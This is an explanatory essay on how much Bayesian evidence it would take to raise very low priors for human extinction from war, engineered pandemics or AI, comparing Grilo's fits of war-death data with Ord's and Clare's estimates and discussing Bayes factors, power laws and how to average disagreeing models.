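# How much evidence it takes to raise estimates of human extinction from AI, biological weapons or nuclear war by orders of magnitude

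## The claim, and the arithmetic of a very large update

Human extinction risk is the probability that no humans remain alive by a given date. Nobody has observed human extinction, so every estimate is indirect. One approach is to measure how quickly smaller disasters, such as wars or epidemics, become rarer as the death toll grows, and extend that trend to the death of everyone. Forecasters call this the outside view, and the set of past events it uses a reference class. The inside view is based on causal details, such as which weapons exist, who might use them and what would happen to the survivors. For nuclear war, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), the two approaches can produce estimates that differ by eight or more orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

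In January 2024, Vasco Grilo, who publishes on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website about how to do the most good with limited resources), used war deaths since 1816 to estimate a yearly probability of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion, that a war kills everyone. The philosopher Toby Ord had published far higher figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of what he calls an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI systems whose goals diverge from human ones).

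Grilo concluded a few months later, in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), that only "extraordinary evidence" could raise such a low estimate far enough to give a nuclear, biological or AI conflict "a decent chance" of causing extinction. He thinks people who arrive at high figures have mostly given the outside view too little weight.

Grilo's claim covers only conflicts, so it excludes scenarios in which an AI system displaces humans without a war. He has said in discussion that a yearly figure like 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ would make no sense for AI risk as a whole. He offers the number as a prior, the probability a person assigns before taking further evidence into account, and not as his best guess of the danger from war.

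Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which he defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on his book, lists three forms this could take: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can undo. Existential risk is therefore at least as large as extinction risk, but Ord's table does not show the difference. For nuclear war, Grilo understands Ord to have assumed an extinction risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. That comes to 1 in 2,000 over a century, half Ord's published figure for existential risk. Ord also warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which the commentary describes as surprisingly confident for such a subject. A factor of three is far smaller than the gap between Ord's estimates and Grilo's.

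### Odds, Bayes factors and bits

To see how much evidence would close the gap, it helps to switch from probabilities to odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

The ratio on the right is the Bayes factor. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true has a factor of one and leaves the odds unchanged. The website Clearer Thinking gives the example of Molly, who may be cheating at a game. If she is as likely to wear a watch when cheating as when playing fairly, her watch is not evidence either way, even though it is consistent with cheating. It is therefore a mistake to test a hypothesis, as people often do, by asking only whether an observation is consistent with it.

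Very large factors are easier to handle in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, and a factor of a thousand is almost ten bits.

Grilo leaves "a decent chance" undefined. Suppose it means 1% over a century. A constant yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ gives 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 1%, so 10⁻⁴ a year is the target. Odds and probabilities are practically the same for numbers this small, and the required Bayes factor is

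10⁻⁴ ÷ (6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 billion,

or about 31 bits. Put another way, even evidence that was certain to appear if the risk is high must have had no more than 1 chance in 1.6 billion of appearing if the risk is low.

Ord's figures, treated for the moment as if they were all extinction and spread evenly over the hundred years, would need factors of the same kind:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, per century | Equivalent yearly rate | Factor above 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Bits |
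|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 160 million | 27 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 billion | 32 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 17 billion | 34 |

The rows for pandemics and AI show little more than the size of the gap, because Grilo's prior was not meant for laboratory accidents or AI takeovers, which are not wars. Counting only extinction, rather than all existential catastrophes, would still leave a large gap. If only one in a thousand of Ord's nuclear catastrophes ended in extinction, the requirement would fall by ten bits, leaving 17. Confusing yearly and century figures would change the required update by a factor of about a hundred, or nearly seven bits.

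The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) writes in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that, under reasonable assumptions, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05) has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as "decisive". The Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their bits add up. Five independent findings with a factor of 100 would be enough to supply 31 bits, as would twenty independent trials with a factor of 3.

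Pieces of evidence are independent, in the sense needed here, if learning one doesn't change the probability of the next, both when we suppose the hypothesis true and when we suppose it false. Suppose ten experts each raise the alarm, and each alarm on its own is ten times more probable if the risk is high. If the experts worked independently, the combined factor is ten billion, which is more than enough. But if all ten ran the same simulation, the first alarm made the other nine certain, and the combined factor is still ten.

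Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that, even if the risk is low, there is a 1% chance that a shared mistake leads all ten experts to sound the alarm. The chance of a false alarm is then at least 1%, so adding more experts who might share the mistake cannot raise the factor above 100. Multiplying Grilo's prior by 100 gives 6.36 × 10⁻¹², which is still too small to change any policy.

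However, evidence about missiles or viruses usually bears on which model of the danger is right, rather than directly on whether the world will end next year. Doubt about which model is right is called model uncertainty. Suppose one model of war puts the yearly risk of extinction as low as Grilo's figure of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. A person's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how much she believes each. If she gives the second model even 1 chance in 1,000, her estimate before seeing any further evidence is already 10⁻⁶ a year, and evidence favoring that model by a Bayes factor of 111, or just under seven bits, raises it to 10⁻⁴. For her overall estimate to be as low as Grilo's figure, she would have to give the second model less than 1 chance in 15 billion.

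That is a lot of confidence to place in an extrapolation from two centuries of wars. Grilo disputes that high-risk models deserve so much weight. But the calculation shows that we can't say how much evidence a large update needs without first saying how confident we are in the model behind the prior.

### An old maxim and its difficulties

Grilo's phrase echoes a slogan of the sceptics' movement, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous, and Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces its popularity to Sagan's 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. A contributor to a linguists' mailing list, in a thread titled *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, found Sagan's wording in the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi said he had coined the phrase, and he had demanded "extraordinary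 proof" in a 1975 letter to a parapsychology journal.

The idea is much older. Deming finds it in eighteenth-century disputes over miracles. Even Arthur Ashley Sykes, a clergyman who defended the biblical miracles, conceded in 1740 that extraordinary facts lose credibility without extraordinary proof. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a founder of probability theory, wrote that the more extraordinary an event, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs".

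David Hume gave the sharpest version in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. He would believe a witness to a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be more miraculous than the event itself. Bayes' theorem gives a similar rule. Testimony makes an event more likely than not only when the chance of getting that testimony falsely is smaller than the event's prior probability. (Strictly, one compares the chance of getting the testimony if the event happened with the chance of getting it if the event didn't, each weighted by its prior probability.) For an event with a prior probability of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of false testimony would have to be even smaller than that.

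Deming thinks modern users have lost Hume's meaning. On his reading, a claim is extraordinary only when a massive body of experience contradicts it exactly, not merely because it is new. It is extraordinary to claim that a stone will hang in the air, because people have watched countless stones fall. Those falls never made it extraordinary to claim that someone could build a heavier-than-air flying machine, since the stones had no wings or engines.

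Deming does not discuss extinction, but his test applies to Grilo's prior. Under his test, the question is whether the wars of the nineteenth century are exact contraries of the claim that an engineered virus could kill everyone. Their death tolls would have been the same whether or not such a virus is possible today, so their Bayes factor for that claim is close to one. Grilo's answer is that weapons improved throughout the period from 1400 to 2000, and conflict deaths over those six centuries still suggest an astronomically low risk. I am not the first reader to find this more persuasive for better guns than for weapons that kill by a new mechanism.

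Deming seems to go wrong by counting observations. He reads Hume as requiring a million and one observations of floating lead to outweigh a million of falling lead. Under Bayes' theorem, a single observation can outweigh a million when it would almost never occur if the claim were false.

### Strong evidence is common

Such observations occur every day. In *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021), Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he spoke, the odds that a given stranger was named Mark Xu were at best 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, he guesses, the listener would have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". His answer therefore carried a Bayes factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital can provide similarly strong evidence. Xu accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but adds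 that "extraordinary evidence might be more common than you think".

A lottery result can provide even stronger evidence. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number from a draw of a million tickets, and that it misprints such numbers one time in a thousand, with every wrong number equally likely. The probability that it prints the true winner is 0.999. The probability that it prints a particular losing number is only about one in a billion, because it must make an error and the error must produce that number out of 999,999 possibilities. The Bayes factor is therefore nearly a billion, so a newspaper with an ordinary error rate has supplied about 30 bits of evidence, almost as much as Grilo's prior requires.

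So the size of the update cannot be the objection by itself. What made the newspaper so informative?

Laplace gave an example of a very large update two hundred years ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. One number is drawn from an urn of a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. He had a 0.9 chance of saying this if 79 was drawn, but only a 0.1 ÷ 999 chance if another number was, because a lie could have named any of 999 wrong numbers. The Bayes factor is therefore about 9,000, which raises the probability that 79 was drawn from 0.1% to 90%.

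In a companion problem from *On the Probability of Testimonies*, Laplace replaces the numbers with a single white ball among black ones. Suppose the witness is the same, the urn holds 999 black balls and the white one, and he announces white. If the ball was black, "white" is the only lie he could tell, so he would say it with probability 0.1. The Bayes factor drops to 9, and the probability that the ball was white is still below 1%. The witness is as honest as before and the event is as improbable, so the factor drops only because there are fewer other things he could have said.

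Mistakes about the name or the lottery number, like mistakes about the numbered tickets, would be spread over a huge range of wrong answers. MacAskill similarly distinguishes claims that are merely unlikely from claims that are "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has odds of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we don't doubt a dealer who turns one up. If the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, we suspect that no one shuffled them, because that explanation predicts the order we saw. A commenter on Xu's essay makes the same point by noting that a stranger who introduces himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore, is less believable than one who introduces himself as Mark Xu.

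*Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu, goes to the opposite extreme. Someone asks the author whether he is evil, and he says "no". Evil people would mostly say the same, so the answer is weak evidence, worth about one bit. A commenter points out that the same "no" is fairly strong evidence that the speaker knows English. The strength of an observation as evidence therefore depends on the question being asked.

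Several of Xu's critics also doubt how far strong evidence can raise confidence. In the discussion of the essay, Marcello Herreshoff supposes that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Inspecting a licence then cannot raise confidence in the holder's name above 99.9%. Evidence of this kind can easily make a wildly improbable idea worth taking seriously, but making it nearly certain is much harder. This limit slightly helps the case for worrying about extinction, which only requires raising the estimate from one in trillions to one in hundreds or thousands, not to 99.9%.

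Xu concedes in *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule* that when he applies the theorem explicitly, he tends to keep his Bayes factors between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1. He thinks this habit may be reasonable, because a person confused enough to do the calculation on paper probably lacks strong evidence. The same reasoning would apply to extinction risk, since people do that calculation on paper.

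### From lottery numbers to forecasts

A forecast can have evidence as strong as the lottery report when it rests on a source that would have reported something else if the claim were false. Physical measurements are often such sources. A laboratory measuring how long a virus survives in air would get a different reading for a fragile virus than for a hardy one, so one careful experiment can overturn a very confident guess. Much of the inside view consists of facts like this, and Xu's reply applies to them.

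The remaining steps, from the survival of a virus to the death of every human, usually rest on argument. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely serious people would be to build a persuasive case for catastrophe even if the risk were low. MacAskill tries to estimate a similar likelihood for a related claim, that the present is the most influential time in history. He starts from a prior of 1 in 100,000, so reaching 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10,000. Then he considers how often people in unremarkable centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the most influential. If that happened in just one of the past hundred centuries, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the Bayes factor can be at most 100, which would raise the estimate only to about 1 in 1,000. He thinks 1% is generous to the claim, because the Reformation, the industrial revolution, two world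 wars and the founding of several religions could all have seemed like such evidence at the time.

MacAskill adds reasons to expect false alarms about new technology in particular. The present is more vivid than the past or future, people who want action on a danger have a motive to conclude that it is large, and earlier generations were alarmed by trains and bicycles. These reasons don't establish that the false-alarm rate is 1%. A specialist could defend a lower rate by showing that similar arguments persuaded no one that harmless technologies were dangerous, but she would need much more evidence to defend a rate of one in a billion.

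Any estimate of extinction risk that claims to have moved far from its starting point therefore has to answer three questions.

The prior may come from a record of similar events or from a curve extended far beyond that record, and the choice can matter more than any later evidence. Grilo's preferred figure in his second analysis of 2024 was 8.98 × 10⁻¹² a year, 140 times the figure in his first, a difference equivalent to about seven bits of evidence.

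The evidence could be an observed event, a measurement, a simulation, a chain of argument or the opinions of people who have read the same arguments. Whoever adds it up has to count each independent piece only once.

A Bayes factor cannot be larger than one divided by the probability of seeing that evidence if the risk were low. People on both sides leave out this probability more often than any other number.

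## War deaths since 1400

Grilo's prior depends on the curves he fitted to past war deaths and extended to human extinction. Fitting a different curve to the same wars can give a risk nine orders of magnitude higher.

### Extending a power law

The best-known curve for data of this kind is the power law, or Pareto distribution. Under a power law, multiplying the size of an event by ten always divides its probability by the same number. As a formula,

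P(at least x deaths) = (m ÷ x)ᵏ

where m is the smallest event that the pattern covers and k sets how fast large events become rare. With k = 1, an event ten times larger is ten times rarer. With k = 2, it is a hundred times rarer. (Many papers report the exponent α instead, which is k + 1.) A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so anyone with a ruler can extend it as far as they like.

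Terrorism is a simple example. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset and his colleagues studied more than 13,000 attacks from the fifty years up to 2008 and found a k of about 1.4, which makes an attack ten times deadlier about 25 times rarer. The deadliest attack killed 2,749 people in New York on 11 September 2001. An attack that killed eight billion people would be 2.9 million times deadlier, and 2.9 million to the power of 1.4 is about a billion. If the world sees one attack like 11 September every fifty years, the chance that terrorists kill everyone in that time is about 1 in a billion. Calculating from the whole fitted line instead of one attack gives about 3 in a billion.

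That estimate extrapolates more than six orders of magnitude beyond the deadliest attack on record, so a small change in slope changes it enormously. When Clauset's team fitted the line to shorter periods, k varied between about 0.75 and 1.75. An attack that killed everyone would be 70,000 times rarer than one as deadly as 11 September at the low end of that range, and 200 billion times rarer at the high end.

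A much shorter extrapolation has already been tested. In the mid-2000s, Physics World's *Global terrorism follows a power law* reported a forecast by Clauset and a colleague that, if the pattern and frequency of attacks stayed the same, another attack at least as severe as 11 September would occur within seven years. None did. This is only weak evidence against the power law, because if such attacks happened once every seven years on average, a seven-year period would still have none 37% of the time.

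### From World War II to everyone

The line for wars is flatter than the line for terrorism. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, a 2016 comparison of war and disaster databases, estimates k at between 0.54 and 0.64 for three datasets of war deaths. At those values, a war ten times deadlier is only about four times rarer.

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths in the Correlates of War, an academic database of wars since 1816. On his curve, any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of killing about 30 million people in battle, roughly twice the battle deaths of World War II, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion. The larger war is more than 250 times deadlier but only 17 times rarer, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5.

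In *How likely is World War III?* (2022), Stephen Clare, a researcher on conflict between great powers, used Braumoeller's curve to make a forecast for the rest of the century. He first doubled the 3 in 10,000, because wars also kill civilians and so could kill everyone with far fewer than eight billion battle deaths. He then considered two hypotheses about how often wars start.

If wars continue at their historical rate of one every two years, there will be about 38 in the 77 years to the end of the century. If each has a 6 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the probability that at least one does is about 2.3%. Clare assumed that if the peace between great powers since 1945 reflects a lasting change, wars would be 80% less frequent and half as likely to kill everyone, which lowers the probability to about 0.23%. He gave the historical rate a weight of 35% and the lasting change 65%. The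 weighted average is 0.95% over 77 years, or 0.0124% a year.

Clare had doubts about the model because it treats every war as a draw from the same distribution, although a border dispute between China and India could clearly escalate further than one between Belize and Guatemala. He also found it hard to imagine how World War II could have escalated until it killed every farmer in Australia. But he saw no decisive reason to rule out a war far larger than any so far, and the power law fitted the wars in his data.

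### The same wars with other curves

Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?* replies to Clare. It also uses Correlates of War data, from 1816 to 2014, but counts deaths by year rather than by war, as a share of the world's population. In the worst year, combatant deaths were 0.150% of the population. Grilo assumed that equally many civilians died, for a total of 0.3%. Extinction would require a death toll about 2.5 orders of magnitude larger, a much shorter extrapolation than the one for terrorism.

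He kept only the worst tenth of the years, about twenty of them, because the pattern among small wars might mislead him about large ones. He then used a software library to fit 111 types of distribution to the logarithms of those years' death rates. Each fitted curve gives a probability that war kills everyone in a given one of these years, which he multiplied by 10% to get the probability for any year. The median across the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, assuming combatants make up half of the dead. It rises to 9.02 × 10⁻¹⁰ if they make up 10%, and falls to 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁵ if they make up 90%.

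The power law was one of the 111 types, and on its own it gave a risk of 0.0122% a year, almost the same as Clare's 0.0124%. The match is this close partly by luck, since Clare's figure includes a discount for the chance of lasting peace and Grilo's does not. But the power law gave about the same risk even though Grilo counted years instead of wars, scaled the deaths by population and discarded nine-tenths of the data, so the gap of nine orders of magnitude comes from the other curves.

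A 2018 study by Clauset leads to a similar estimate. He estimated a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within the next 1,339 years, or about 0.05% a year. He did not estimate the chance of extinction, but extending his estimate to eight billion deaths with a k of 0.6 gives about 0.015% a year.

Grilo's most important alternative is the generalised Pareto distribution, whose extra parameter lets the line bend. In his fit, the line bends down so steeply that it reaches a maximum death toll short of extinction, so the estimated extinction risk is exactly zero. The straight and bent lines are almost the same across the bad years in the data, when wars killed between 0.0153% and 0.150% of humanity as combatants, and they separate only beyond the deadliest year on record.

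Grilo's second data set in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* is Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which covers the 601 years from 1400 to 2000. It includes civilian deaths, but the early record has large gaps. At Grilo's request, Brecke guessed that the catalogue captures 3 to 5% of conflict deaths in 1400, about 10% in 1700 and 90% in 1900, though he described these numbers as "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo used them to scale up the recorded deaths.

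This time Grilo relied mainly on power laws, and fitted them to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years:

| Years in the fit | Share of humanity killed in the mildest of them | Yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 47.8%, about 287 years | 0.0341% | about 0.0124%, Clare's figure |
| Worst 22%, 132 years | 0.1% | about 0.001% |
| Worst 32 years | about 0.6% | 8.98 × 10⁻¹² |

Every curve is a power law, yet excluding the milder years from the fit lowers the estimated risk by seven orders of magnitude. A year ten times deadlier is roughly 11 times rarer in the fit to about half the years, and roughly 25,000 times rarer in the fit to the worst 32. Grilo prefers the steeper curve because the worst years are the closest to extinction, and he thinks 32 of them are enough for a reliable fit.

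Most of those 32 years may come from a single war. Grilo traces the peak in the data to the Thirty Years' War, which spanned 31 calendar years, from 1618 to 1648. If so, the sample is closer to one observation than to 32. In each of the thirty or so worst years, war killed between about 0.6% and 0.992% of humanity. On a graph, thirty similar years with nothing above them form a steep drop, and a line fitted to that drop will predict almost no chance of anything worse.

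The height of the cliff also depends on Brecke's guesses, which multiply the recorded deaths of the 1630s by eleven or twelve. Without that correction, the worst years were during the two world wars.

Grilo also fitted the 111 distributions to the data for these six centuries. The power law, which had previously given a risk above zero, now gave zero, while the generalised Pareto went from zero to 0.035% a year, which is higher than Clare's estimate. He thinks the generalised Pareto fits these data badly, and the change in its result is one reason he stopped relying on this method.

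### How much a good fit can show

Clauset read a draft of the Correlates of War analysis, and *Can a war cause human extinction?* includes his objections along with Grilo's answers.

Grilo argued that the line for war deaths slopes down more steeply at the far end, so a straight line overstates the risk. Clauset replied that the far end contains the fewest events and therefore the most noise. A small sample would often appear to bend even if wars followed a perfect power law. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he likewise says that testing for a power law requires specialised tools because uncertainty tends to be greatest among the largest events.

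Grilo accepts that the far end is noisy but still counts the bend as some evidence. He adds that the line has to bend somewhere, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. He thinks this prior knowledge should count for more when the data are noisy.

But a limit on deaths doesn't tell us where the bend begins. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb had to deal with the same limit in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), a study of 565 conflicts over two thousand years. A plain power law fitted to their data would have an infinite average death toll, which is impossible. They therefore stretched the scale so that the death of everyone moved out to infinity. If H is the number of people alive, a war that kills Y of them goes to approximately

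−H × ln(1 − Y ÷ H)

on the new scale. For small wars this is almost equal to Y, so nothing changes. They then studied the tail on the stretched scale and converted the results back.

Like Grilo's bent curve, a power law on the stretched scale gives zero probability to a war that kills everyone. However, a war that leaves one person in a thousand alive is at only 6.9H on that scale. With a k of 0.6, such a war would be about a third as likely as an extinction-level war under the plain power law. The limit on deaths therefore doesn't rule out a very high risk of a war that kills almost everyone.

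Clauset also objected to Grilo's use of R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, to judge the curves. Of the 111 types of curve, 102 had an R² of at least 99.7%, but Clauset said that a high R² is a poor guide to whether a curve fits data with a heavy tail. The details of the method support this objection. Grilo compared each curve with a bar chart of the data and set the number of bars to the square root of the number of data points, which gives four or five bars for about twenty years of data. Many flexible curves can match five bars almost perfectly and still diverge widely beyond the data. Across all 111 types, the yearly risk ranges from 0 to 2.95%.

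Clauset recommended testing which curves are statistically plausible, keeping every one that passes, and resampling the data to see how uncertain each one is. Grilo agrees that this would be better. Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman had already compared several curves on war data in 2009. The power law passed, but so did other curves, including the lognormal, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law's.

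In *Rah Power Laws*, the economist Robin Hanson drew a conclusion more favourable to the power law from tests of this kind, because no specific alternative did significantly better. He lists k for wars as 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.2. A war with eight billion battle deaths would have about 470 times as many as World War II. The power law makes the larger war about 22 times rarer if k is 0.5 and about 250 times rarer if k is 0.9, so uncertainty about k changes the estimate by about one order of magnitude. The other eight orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about whether the power law still holds for wars that large.

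Clare thinks the power law deserves some extra credit because it has at least some theory behind it, while he knows of none for the other curves. One physical model, in which armed groups keep merging and breaking apart, produces a power law for the deaths in individual attacks, with an α near 2.5. According to *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, several studies of conflicts that began after the prediction appeared in 2005 have confirmed it. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) connects attacks to whole wars by simulating wars made up of such attacks and then analysing them as if they were real.

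This is better support than a line that fits the data well, but the model describes how fighting groups form and clash. It was not built to predict whether anyone would go on killing after states and armies had collapsed. Grilo objects that the theory must fail at some point. Under a power law, a war with 800 million deaths is as likely to reach 8 billion as a war with 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, but there are not 80 billion people to kill. That is true, though Cirillo and Taleb's stretched scale removes the impossible wars without making the very large ones much rarer.

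Clauset concluded that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and that nobody should believe the estimates for the extreme tail. Grilo concedes that his figures could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Clauset's criticism applies equally to Clare's figure. It makes it hard to be very confident in either 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻⁴, but it gives no reason to choose the higher figure.

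### Old wars and new weapons

In a comment on Grilo's post, Clare conceded that his estimate was too high and that he should have allowed for other curves, but he thought Grilo's estimate was too low.

His main complaint was that wars are not all draws from one unchanging distribution. He argued that World War II was so much larger than earlier wars because machine guns, bombs and globalisation had changed what was possible in war, that this has changed again since, and that a method that ignores such changes will underestimate the danger. Grilo again points to the improvement of weapons since 1400, and adds that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear upward trend over that time. Military spending also fell as a share of the world economy between 1960 and 2000 and has stayed roughly flat since. Grilo also expects the power to prevent harm to grow along with the power to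 cause it.

Grilo's answer is convincing against the idea that better weapons automatically make wars deadlier, but less convincing against the idea that they raise the maximum possible death toll. States have held thousands of nuclear warheads for decades without firing them at each other, so those warheads have not added to recorded war deaths. The trend in deaths could therefore stay flat even if the maximum possible toll had grown a hundredfold.

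Clare was also uneasy about counting years rather than wars. A major war lasts several years, so the years are not independent, and one terrible year makes the next more likely. Grilo defends counting years with the example of a century-long war that kills eight billion people. Humanity would survive it if enough children were born in the meantime, so the deaths in a whole war can exceed the population without causing extinction. He also points out that the power law gives nearly the same risk either way. This does not resolve the concern for the 32 worst years of the Conflict Catalog, because one long war may account for much of that result.

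Finally, Clare thought that a prior of 1 in 15.7 trillion must be wrong because it is so small. He cited the war in Ukraine, the tension over Taiwan, more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and military interest in biotechnology and AI as signs that the world is more likely to destroy itself than once in 15 trillion years. He also doubted that ordinary evidence could raise such a low prior to a sensible level.

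Grilo replied that people have no reliable intuition for the difference between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁴. When they don't understand an event, they tend to choose a probability between 1% and 99% because that range covers nearly all of the linear scale, even though most of the possibilities on a logarithmic scale are below 1%. His objection is reasonable, because a list of frightening headlines would have been just as easy to write in many earlier decades, and Clare doesn't estimate how any item on the list would kill everyone.

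Grilo also argued that if his method had a fundamental flaw, Clare's would probably share it, since both extend a curve fitted to the same wars. Finding such a flaw should then leave us without a usable prior, rather than with Clare's number after a small adjustment. But without a usable prior, we would have no grounds for an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ either, because being that sure something won't happen requires a method we trust almost completely.

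### Averaging curves that disagree

Grilo's 100 best-fitting curves give a median estimate of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Their mean is 0.132% a year, which is about 20 billion times higher than the median and ten times higher than Clare's estimate. Choosing the mean or the median can therefore create or remove the whole update calculated in the first section.

In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for using something close to the mean of different models' estimates. Suppose exactly one of ten models of the tail is right, each has a 10% chance of being that one, and the data barely distinguish them. The overall estimate, weighted by those chances, is then the mean of the ten estimates. If one model gives a risk of 1% a year and the other nine give zero, the overall risk is 0.1% a year. The median would be zero, as if the first model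 had no chance of being right.

Grilo agrees in theory, since war deaths cannot follow two different distributions at once. But he thinks the mean works badly in practice because one extreme estimate can determine the result. The estimates from his 33 best-fitting curves average about 10⁻¹³ a year. The 34th curve gives 2.19 × 10⁻⁴, and including it raises the mean to 6.45 × 10⁻⁶, an increase of nearly eight orders of magnitude. He would give that curve far less weight than the rest, perhaps almost none.

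He also cites experience with forecasters. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median prediction has been more accurate than the mean. The forecasting group Samotsvety has removed the highest and lowest forecasts and then taken the geometric mean of the rest (the nth root of the product of n numbers). When seven forecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in a given month, their answers ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million.

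The case for these methods rests on examples like this one. An outsider gives an event a 10% chance, while an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 1 in 10,000, so it barely reflects the insider's information. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

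An insider who says 1 in 10,000 probably knows something that the outsider doesn't, whereas one of Grilo's curves that gives 10⁻¹⁴ is fitted to the same twenty years of data as another that gives 10⁻⁴. Its answer is lower because of its shape. The 111 types of curve are also the ones that the programmers of a statistics library happened to include. Adding fifty more with thin tails would lower the median without any new evidence about war.

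The median depends on how many of the best-fitting curves Grilo includes. It is exactly zero for the ten best and rises above zero only when he includes at least 84. The mean also varies, from 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the ten best curves to 0.132% for the hundred best. The geometric mean is zero however many curves he includes, because it multiplies the estimates together and the best-fitting curve gives a risk of zero.

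Grilo asked Jaime Sevilla for a second opinion. Sevilla saw the appeal of the median but favored the mean. He took the result as a sign that "your uncertainty is dominated by the possibility of a fat tail", and thought the priority should be to rule that tail out. That seems right, but the mean is correct for properly weighted models, and a hundred curves from a software library should not simply be weighted equally, so the figure of 0.132% deserves no more trust than 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴.

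Later in the same discussion, Grilo made his best argument for giving the fat-tailed curves less weight. He calculated that the yearly risk could be as high as 0.0122% only if war had at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone in any year when it killed at least a tenth of humanity. He finds that chance far too high. Clare thought it high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate might be ten times too large.

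Grilo then looked at a curve on which that chance is 1.44%, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 3.41 × 10⁻⁷. This is 360 times lower than Clare's estimate but still five million times higher than Grilo's prior. To get down to 10⁻¹⁴, one has to be almost certain either that no war will kill a tenth of humanity or that such a war wouldn't go on to kill the rest.

### Moving weight between models

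A model that gives a high risk can dominate the overall estimate even if it gets little weight, as in the earlier example of two models of war. The power law is a real example. Someone who finds Grilo's case mostly convincing might give 1% weight to a power law that puts the risk at 10⁻⁴ a year, and 99% to curves on which it is practically zero. Her overall estimate is then 10⁻⁶ a year, 16 million times Grilo's prior.

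To stay near that prior, she would have to cut the power law's weight to about 1 in 1.6 billion. The statistics don't come close to justifying such a low weight, since the power law passed the tests that Clauset and his colleagues ran on war data.

Grilo might answer with an argument he quotes in the discussion from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky uses a simple Bayesian model in which the prior centres on zero with a standard deviation of one. If an estimate of X has a margin of error as large as X itself, it justifies an expected value of only X ÷ (X² + 1). Once X exceeds one, a larger estimate justifies a smaller expected value. This is a good rule for a speculative charity that promises astronomical benefits, but it is less clear why it should apply to the power law, which fits the known wars about as well as its rivals do and has the simpler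 formula.

Once the estimate is a weighted average, evidence changes it by changing the weights. Raising the power law's weight from 1% to 50% means moving the odds from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes a Bayes factor of 99, or between six and seven bits of evidence. The estimate is then 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 0.5% over a century. The calculation that started from a single prior of 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ took 31 bits to reach an estimate only twice as high. Evidence for the power law cannot raise the estimate above the 10⁻⁴ a year that the power law itself gives, so defending a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 requires a different model and an argument for it.

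Clare had used the same method for a different question in *How likely is World War III?*. Before considering the long peace, he gave a 65% probability to great-power wars being as frequent as ever and 35% to their having become rarer. If they were as frequent as ever, there would be only a 21% chance of 77 years without one. After considering the long peace, he reversed the two probabilities, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 3.4.

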